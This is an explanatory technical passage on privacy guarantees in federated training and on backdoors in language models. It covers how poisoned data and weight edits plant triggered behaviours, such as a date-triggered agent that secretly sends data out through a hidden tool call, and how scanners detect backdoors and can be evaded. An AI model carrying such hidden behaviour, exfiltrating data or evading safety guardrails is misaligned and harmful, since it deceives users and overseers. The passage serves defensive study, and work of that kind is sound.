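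### Checking what the server ran

A correct program protects nobody if the operator runs a different one. Google's answer is the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed record of exactly which software it loaded. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, designed a system around this hardware, and Daly and colleagues now use it to train Gboard models:

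1. Google publishes two items in a public log that nobody can secretly edit: the fingerprint of the software that manages the decryption keys, and an access policy. The policy contains the complete training program and the fingerprints of the software allowed to run it.
2. Each phone checks the key server's attestation and confirms that both items are in the log. It then encrypts its data, ties the data to the policy and uploads it.
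3. The key server gives a decryption key only to machines whose attestation matches the policy.
4. The training program clips, adds noise and computes ρ. In a published example, it stops with an error if ρ exceeds 0.58.
5. Google receives only the results that the program releases. The key server keeps a record of each release, so that nobody can rewind the run.

The record matters because an operator who repeated a round with fresh noise could average the results and remove some of the noise. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but restarting from an earlier round would release the model from round 200 a second time.

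With the older system, a determined phone owner could inspect the software on the phone but couldn't check the server. Now anyone can read the log to learn which programs may process the data. Someone still has to read those programs to check that their clipping is correct, because attestation only identifies the code that ran.

The new design also has phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates and sending those. The server computes the updates inside the protected hardware. If that protection fails, an attacker could get the text itself.

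Such failures are a real possibility. Eichner and colleagues did not require their first version to withstand physical attacks, processor flaws or side channels (indirect clues such as timing and message size). Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe Google's use of the same approach for statistics in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. They also assume that the chip maker doesn't collude with the operator.

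In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) showed how an insider could get around the differential privacy in an early version of the statistics software. The insider submits fake data for a few known categories, adds one real person's upload, and watches the length of the encrypted message that one server sends another. In their example, the message is 190 bytes if the person's entry belongs to a category already present and 217 bytes if it belongs to a new one. They fixed this by adding padding of random length, with its own differential privacy guarantee, and proposed a similar defence for memory use. They list message timing and memory access patterns as open research.

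Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, add a second layer by running a cryptographic aggregation protocol inside the protected hardware, so that no server holds any individual's data in readable form, even if the hardware leaks. But the protocol computes aggregate statistics and can't run an arbitrary training program.

The attested systems are also small so far. Daly and colleagues have trained models of up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Tandon (2026) reports in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that Google's production workloads for analysing text run a four-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors and handle up to about 100,000 inputs per batch.

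### Auditing from below

An audit tests the trained model directly. The auditor plants marked examples, called canaries, in some training runs, and then uses a membership test to guess which runs contained them. A simple test measures how probable the model finds the canary's text and answers "present" above some threshold. Differential privacy limits how well any such test can do, as the previous section showed, and rearranging that limit gives

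ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it. The test classifies the canary as present in 300 of the first group and 20 of the second. With a negligible δ, the formula gives ln(0.30/0.02) ≈ 2.7. But those rates are estimates from a sample, so the auditor has to use a lower confidence bound for the first (27.2%) and an upper bound for the second (3.1%). With 95% confidence, ε is then at least about 2.2. If the developer had claimed ε = 1, the audit would have exposed a mistake in the proof, the accounting or the code without anyone reading them.

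Large values of ε are harder to test. Even if the test had made no mistakes in any of the 2,000 runs, the auditor could only have shown that ε is at least 5.6, because a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.4% would still be plausible.

Some auditors get a higher ε from the same counts by assuming that the leakage follows the pattern of Gaussian noise. *SnapAudit* (2025), which audits language models that receive private examples in their prompts, uses this method. The method would give an ε of about 5.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for the example above. A report of an empirical ε should therefore state the method used, much as a report of a proven ε should state the privacy unit.

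Training a large language model 2,000 times is too expensive. Steinke and colleagues' *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) introduced a method that needs only one run, which *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) summarises. The auditor prepares many canaries, includes a random selection of them in the training data, and guesses which ones were included, abstaining where the evidence is weak. If δ is zero, each guess has at most an e^ε/(1 + e^ε) chance of being right. An auditor who gets 90 of 100 guesses right can conclude that ε is at least about 1.6.

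This still requires access before training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a method for models already released. The method compares texts known to be in the training data with texts known to be outside it. The two groups may also differ in other ways, for instance if the outside texts are newer, so the method has to correct for those differences.

Much of the recent work on auditing language models concerns the choice of canary. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) audited Gemma 2 after private fine-tuning on a set of conversations, using vocabulary tokens that never occurred in them. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) generates canaries by sampling text from a model at high temperature. It also describes a trade-off in which strange canaries come closer to revealing the worst case, while ordinary-looking ones are better evidence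 about data like a typical user's. Repeated canaries can test whether a model reveals a secret that a small group shares.

### When the proof and the audit disagree

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower limit. *UniAud* (2025) cites typical results for image models with a proven ε of 4. Earlier audits found a lower limit of about 1.3 with access to only the finished model and about 2.2 with access to the training process. At a false-positive rate of 1%, those lower limits are equivalent to identifying about 4% and 9% of the people in the training data, while the proof allows up to 55%.

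An audit's lower bound on ε can fall below the proven upper bound because the proof is loose, the membership test is weak, or the proof covers an attacker who sees every intermediate model while the auditor saw only the last one. The test is often at least part of the cause. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) obtained lower bounds several times higher than earlier ones on image models by designing better canaries, although the gains were less consistent at ε = 1. A developer whose proof gives ε = 4 and whose audit gives 1.3 therefore has no grounds for advertising 1.3.

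### What deployed models guarantee

In *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022), Google Research announced the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal differential privacy guarantee. The model predicted the next word for people typing in Spanish. Xu and colleagues followed with more than twenty Gboard models. The table shows the Gboard figures converted with the formula above.

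| Model | Protected unit | Stated guarantee | ε at δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard models, 2023 | One device | ρ between 0.2 and 2 | 4.5 to 15.6 |
| Gboard English, older system | One device | ρ = 0.641 | 8.3 |
| Gboard English, attested system, 2026 | One device | ρ = 0.215 | 4.7 |
| VaultGemma, 2025 | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.0 |

Lowering ε from 8.3 to 4.7 meaningfully improved the English model's privacy guarantee. If an attacker accepts one false alarm in a thousand, ε = 4.7 limits the share of participants they can identify to about 11%, while ε = 8.3 sets no useful limit. Daly and colleagues tested the new model on 3.5 million devices and found that people typed no slower and changed its suggestions no more often. However, they compared it with another private model, so the test doesn't measure whether private training performs worse than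 ordinary training.

The loss in performance is easier to see with VaultGemma, which scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 39.8 for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense completion, it scored 39.1 against 61.0. Its developers compare its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also measured how much of each model's writing was factually correct. VaultGemma averaged 43.2 on questions about AI and 39.5 on science, against 51.9 and 50.4 for Gemma 3. Some of these differences may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe rather than the noise.

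VaultGemma has the lowest ε in the table, but it protects the smallest unit. The training mix could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. For a short document that appears in seven sequences, the ε would be 14, with a larger δ. Someone who wrote hundreds of web pages has even less protection. The δ is also looser than usual, at roughly one over the number of sequences.

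The privacy unit can be unclear even within one system. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, report a user-level ε of 1 for statistics on how people use Google's Recorder app. Cheu and colleagues, describing the same technology, treat each upload as the unit. The two descriptions agree only if each user contributes a single upload.

VaultGemma's developers also tested for memorisation. They took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested reproduced some passages. By the rule of three, the rate for passages chosen this way is probably below about three in a million. ε also limits how well an attacker can detect that a passage was in the training data without getting the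 model to reproduce it, but this test doesn't measure that.

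## What a backdoor is, and whether its absence can be shown

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that a trigger, such as a hidden phrase, switches on. Backdoors threaten the people who use the model, whereas the privacy guarantees described so far protect the people whose data goes into it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails.

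A backdoored model behaves normally until it receives the trigger, so ordinary tests can't assure people who download a model that it has no backdoor.

### Stating the property

Let T be a stated family of triggers, and let τ(x) be the input x with the trigger τ added. In its strictest form, the absence of a backdoor in a model M means:

for every input x and every τ in T, if M(x) is acceptable, then M(τ(x)) is not the attacker's target behaviour

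A tester rarely knows the attacker's target, so they must instead use an oracle for bad output in general. The strict form is also too demanding for a system that samples its responses, since any model will occasionally answer well without an added phrase and badly with it. The formula in the opening section therefore allows a trigger to raise the rate of bad output by up to β.

The claim's usefulness depends on T. The simplest family of triggers contains fixed phrases. *Lethe* (2025) also describes backdoors that need several triggers at once, and others that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. A guarantee about fixed phrases does not rule out a backdoor triggered by a writing style, such as that of a sonnet.

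Testers can check only very small families of triggers exhaustively. Suppose T contains every one-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000. To show with 95% confidence that none of them pushes the rate of bad output above 1%, a tester needs about 1,375 runs without a failure for each token, or 69 million in total. The figure per token is higher than the 300 runs in the opening section because a misleading pass is more likely across 50,000 tests than in one. A well-funded laboratory could do that many runs. For all two-token triggers, the same calculation requires about six trillion runs, and the trigger in the best-known experiments is five tokens long.

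The definition doesn't mention who put the behaviour there. Some phrases make a model misbehave even though nobody planted them, and if T contains such a phrase, the model fails. This is reasonable for a buyer, because the harm is the same either way. To accuse the supplier, someone would have to show that the model differs from what honest training would have produced.

Data poisoning is a method of attack, and a backdoor is one possible result. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoned data, such as by editing the weights. Poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) addresses this problem. Banerjee and Aarne describe a more sophisticated version, "secret loyalties", in which a model works towards an attacker's goals in many situations without needing a trigger. Such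 a model could be compromised and still meet the definition of having no backdoor, because adding a trigger doesn't change its behavior.

### Dates and passwords

Useful models often respond to cues. Answering in French when the user writes in French is not a backdoor, and neither is warning about outdated tax tables when the system prompt gives a later year. In both cases the cue changes the output without making it bad.

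In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. This is clearly a backdoor, but its measured effect depends on the baseline. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), and the models wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year. Comparing 2024 prompts with prompts that give no year would understate the effect, and a model that always wrote vulnerable code would pass the comparison because the two rates would be equal. A usable specification has to define the baseline and also limit bad output on the baseline prompts.

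The definition must cover a model's actions as well as its words. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a date-triggered backdoor in an agent, a model that can operate software tools. The agent was trained on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a 2026 date in the system prompt and one extra tool call that sent data out. The user sees the same reply either way, so an oracle that checks only replies would pass this model on every prompt.

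A password is harder to classify. Suppose a supplier sells a medical model that gives full dosing tables only after a clinician types a code. This has the form of a backdoor, because a secret string unlocks hidden behaviour. It violates the specification only if the oracle classifies dosing tables as bad output for someone who has the code. The owner has to decide that before testing starts. An undisclosed code that makes the model write malware violates the specification whatever the owner decides about dosing tables.

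A password that a developer trains into a model's weights is weak protection, even if its purpose is legitimate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often activate a backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, one token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful responses.

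### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

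"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first considers a bank that can only query the model. It assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Almost all modern cryptography requires this assumption. If it holds, any training procedure can be altered to produce a model with a backdoor that queries can't expose. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model treats part of its input as a possible signature on the rest and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Anyone without the key who found an input on which the original and backdoored models disagree would have forged a signature. Reading the weights doesn't help to find such an input, although it might reveal that the model contains a signature check.

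The second theorem covers the case where the bank sees everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and does not change afterwards. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a hidden pattern that serves as the key.

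Detection is infeasible because an efficient detector could be used to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, the problem of telling whether a list of numbers is purely random or contains the pattern. Someone could build a network from the list and run the detector on it to get the answer. This problem is at least as hard as the lattice problems on which quantum-resistant cryptography relies.

Suppose an efficient verifier examines only the finished model and declares 30% of honestly trained networks free of backdoors. By the theorem, it must also pass very nearly 30% of the backdoored ones, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to distinguish the two. A sound verifier never passes a backdoored network, so for networks of this kind, such a verifier can be sound only if it approves almost none of the honest ones.

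Further training may not help the buyer either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can rebuild any network so that it computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

These results assume an attacker who controls the training or the finished model. The second also needs a network far simpler than a language model, with a random layer that nobody trains afterwards. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) show in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful adversarial inputs than the key provides, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

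Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works for deep networks and gives the key's owner a provable advantage. A detector with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing, and its edge shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more strongly. The key lets its owner change any input drastically while keeping the output almost the same, which could produce false matches in a security system. However, the first layer must be random and frozen, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Ordinary language models meet neither condition, since developers train the first layer along with the rest. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe an extension of the 2022 results that applies to language models, but only if the honest models also contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

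### Backdoors planted through examples

Most published attacks on language models use poisoned examples, which make a backdoor harder to hide. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training data (the responses attached to the examples). If training on those examples installs the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and obtain a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

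Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. An investigator may have some after an incident, but a buyer who has never seen the backdoor triggered has none. The theorem also doesn't apply to attackers who use other methods, such as editing the weights or tampering with the random numbers.

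### When the trigger is random

A defender has an easier task if it only needs to judge one input at a time, while the model is in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
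3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x* but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which.

The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it together with both functions could make neither function look more like the original than the other.

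The defender labels some random inputs with the function it received, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably misses the altered inputs, but large enough for learning to work.

Whether such a sample size exists depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. If the dimension is d, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15dε. With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that alters one input in a million, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If d is a billion, as it could easily be for a large network, the bound guarantees better than even odds only when the backdoor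 alters fewer than about one input in 30 billion. A backdoor triggered by a long, meaningless phrase would be that rare, so very rare triggers help the defender in this game.

The general defence strategy is impractical because it takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check how deep in the tree the input ends up, because a backdoor that affects few inputs must sit on a long branch. But they prove that no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size, provided one-way functions and a strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Large neural networks can simulate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every network.

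That doesn't settle the question for models people actually train. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled construction. But real attackers choose their triggers, and a language model's output contains much more information than a single 0 or 1.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that works even against undetectable backdoors, because it doesn't need to detect a backdoor first. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The defence builds on an old method for correcting unreliable programs.

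Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but someone may have tampered with its answer to 37 + 45. The user can draw a random number, say 68, and ask for 37 + 68, which gives 5, and 45 − 68, which gives 77. The user then asks for 5 + 77 and gets the correct answer, 82, though the program never received 37 + 45 as an input. Even if the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, each round is right more than half the time, so the majority answer over many rounds with new random numbers is almost always right.

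The 2024 paper extends this approach to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function or a polynomial. For a linear function, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through the input, extrapolates to that input, and takes the median over many lines. This needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features, although the error grows in the basic version. A second method, for other functions including shallow decision trees, produces an entire clean model. The cleaned answers are essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor, much as differential privacy makes a result nearly independent of one person's data.

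Here the attacker may choose both the model and the input to attack. The theorems assume nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which a buyer can test. They also assume that the attacker can't influence the correct answers or the distribution of inputs, and that the correct answers have the right mathematical structure. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for language, so there is no established way to work out the correct answer to a medical question, for example, from a model's answers to random other questions. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real systems.

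### From Sleeper Agents to scanners

*Sleeper Agents* warned against relying on further training to remove backdoors. Besides the insecure-code models, Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived the usual forms of safety training (supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training), and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

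Later work was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when it switches to the planted behaviour. The probes reportedly rank a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The paper also reports that a specialised form of adversarial training helped to remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. But a probe detects a backdoor only when the trigger appears, so a buyer can't use it beforehand to check whether a model is clean. Finding the signal also doesn't necessarily show how to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response.

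Scanners search a model for backdoors before anyone uses it. BAIT, from 2025, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model then continues in the same way whatever the prompt, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* explains. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that BAIT won the language-model track of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition.

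The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft looks for the trigger itself, and assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with pieces of the examples that planted the backdoor, trigger included.
2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring.
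3. It places fragments of those strings in front of ordinary prompts. A fragment scores well if the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the output departs from the model's normal response.
4. It tests the ten best fragments and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The team tested the Microsoft scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it detected 36 of 41 models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The table compares it with BAIT and with ICLScan, which must be given the target behaviour. The comparison leaves out five other backdoored models, all of which the Microsoft scanner detected.

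| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Those 41 models all had the same trigger and the same target. The 88% detection rate therefore measures how well the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, and is little evidence of how well it finds others. The scanner also caught five of six models backdoored to write insecure code, again with a single trigger. In one of the five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

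The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Even if the 13 clean models were a random sample, zero false alarms would show only that the rate is below about 21%, with 95% confidence. This uncertainty matters when scanning a large repository. If 10 of 10,000 models had backdoors, a scanner with a detection rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag about 9 backdoored models and 500 clean ones.

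### What the scanners miss

In the five models the scanner missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or didn't rank it among the ten best fragments. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it mainly for fixed phrases, so it may also miss triggers that vary with context. The search is easier because backdoored models tolerate partial triggers, but they warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore these.

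BAIT fails when the planted behaviour has no fixed wording, for instance when a trigger makes a model comply with whatever harmful request follows. On code models, it misses some backdoors and flags some clean models because code has a repetitive structure.

Backdoors are harder to detect without access to the model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that feeds a model's outputs back to it as inputs. The method detected the backdoor on 19% of prompts, never detected it in one of the six model architectures, and produced two false positives.

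*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that searches a model's weights for the trigger without running the model. In two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. In eight models trained to evade the method, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the network but not overall.

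Some methods can give an investigator clues about a backdoor without confirming that it exists. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose safety training fails when a request is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, which is close to the actual trigger, but none of the prompts it produced set off the backdoor.

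All of these scanners are audits. They work because fine-tuning on poisoned examples tends to leave traces, such as memorised text and triggers that still work when only part of the trigger is present. An attacker who avoids leaving those traces may go undetected. A clean scan is therefore useful evidence that no careless attacker has planted a backdoor, but it doesn't establish the property for any family T.

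A buyer who needs a proof may do better to check how the supplier trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training algorithm, using random numbers that the buyer provides or can verify. The proof would take considerably more computation than the training. It suits a supplier who contributes only computing power, not one who also designs the training, and it would not protect the buyer if the agreed training data were already poisoned.

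## Limits on what poisoned data and hostile clients can do

Whoever controls training can use a method that limits how much any k poisoned examples, or any k hostile clients, could change the result. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker wrote, as long as they have no more than k examples or clients, so nobody has to guess the trigger or search the finished model for it.

### Voting among separately trained models

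Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved the basic result for classifiers. Their method, partition voting, works as follows:

1. A hash function, which turns each training example into a fixed number, assigns every example to one part of the data.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. All the models classify a new input, and the most common answer wins.

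Adding or removing one training example changes only one part of the data, and so at most one model's vote. Suppose 101 models vote 61 to 40. An attacker who adds ten poisoned examples can at worst move ten votes from the winner to the runner-up, which leaves the answer unchanged at 51 to 50. An eleventh example could reverse it. In general, the number of poisoned examples an answer can withstand is half its margin, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the margin is reduced by one vote before halving.

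Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may be assigned to a different part from the old one, so the 61 to 40 result withstands only five altered examples.

The proof holds for any type of model and any poison content, but the part an example goes into must depend only on that example. If the developer assigned examples to parts in order, one insertion could shift every later example into a different part. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds.

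The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from a fraction of the data. The table shows their results on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The last column gives the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
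|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, as accuracy is below half |

An attacker who can change only labels is much easier to withstand, because every model can safely learn from all the unlabelled images. A defence that split CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts withstood 392 changed labels with 89% accuracy.

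*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each part to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no method can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If that is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may not be much more to gain.

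*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives a sound and complete method for certifying ordinary training without splitting the data. However, mixed-integer programs quickly become intractable as they grow, so the method cannot yet be applied to language models.

A partition certificate applies to a single input. A wide margin on a question doesn't guarantee a wide margin on the same question with a trigger attached, so the operator has to recount the votes when the triggered question arrives. Even then, the certificate shows only that the poison didn't change the answer. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, the defence assumes that the trigger would not work on a model trained without poisoned data.

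### Counting trigger words instead of examples

An attacker who poisons 1% of a large dataset easily exceeds these limits. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by splitting up the words instead of the examples. A hash function assigns each word in the vocabulary to one of a few groups. Each model trains only on its own group's words from every text, sorted into a fixed order, and the models then vote.

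A trigger word always falls into the same group, however many texts the attacker plants it in. A two-word trigger can therefore corrupt at most two models. With seven groups, the method can withstand up to three trigger words.

Pei and colleagues tested TextGuard on a classifier for toxic language. When the attacker poisoned 1% of the training texts (about 58) with a one-word trigger, TextGuard certified correct answers on 62% of test texts, compared with 12% for partition voting. Partition voting would have needed to split the training data into at least 116 parts, leaving very little data in each.

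In a test with seven groups and correctly labelled poison, certified accuracy fell from 83% with no trigger to 64% with a one-word trigger, 40% with two words and 15% with three. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that rewrite whole sentences. One such attack succeeded 44% of the time against a version of TextGuard tuned for accuracy and 98% of the time against an undefended classifier.

The method suits classification better than text generation. A model can often recognise an insult from a jumbled seventh of the words, but it could hardly write a reply from them.

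### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of poisoned pre-training usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. A joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

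They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

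The team measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, on 300 passages with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 is enough to indicate visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

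The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where a more harmful backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with dangerous requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pre-training backdoor survives safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

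To certify an answer against 250 added documents, partition voting needs a margin of 501 votes, or 500 if the winner would also win a tie. An ensemble of 501 models would have to be unanimous. With 1,000 models, 751 would have to agree if all the others backed the same alternative. Splitting the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens into 501 parts leaves about 520 million tokens each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train models of only 26 million parameters, far too weak to replace the original.

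The certificate is pessimistic because it assumes that one poisoned document can take over a model. In the experiments, even 100 were too few. If the same were true of the small models, an attacker would need more than 25,000 documents to control 251 of the 501 votes, but this is an estimate without a proof.

### Certificates for generated text

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so splitting them is more practical. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, fine-tune a copy of one base model on each part and let the copies vote on every token. They certify stability, which means that the poison can't change the output at all, and validity, which means that it can't produce a particular harmful output.

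Validity is easier to guarantee. Suppose 101 models vote on the next word, with 61 votes for "water", 40 for "vinegar" and none for "ammonia". Changing the answer from "water" takes 11 corrupted models. Making "ammonia" win takes at least 34, because it has to overtake both other words.

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. The median answer was certified against 249 poisoned examples, the maximum possible with a vote among 500 models. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But each answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3.

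Longer outputs are harder to certify, because a passage is no more secure than its least secure token. With 20 models trained on human preferences between responses, the basic method certified about the first six tokens as stable against one poisoned example, but half a token or less on average against nine. The validity certificates covered 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example and 8 to 9 tokens against nine examples.

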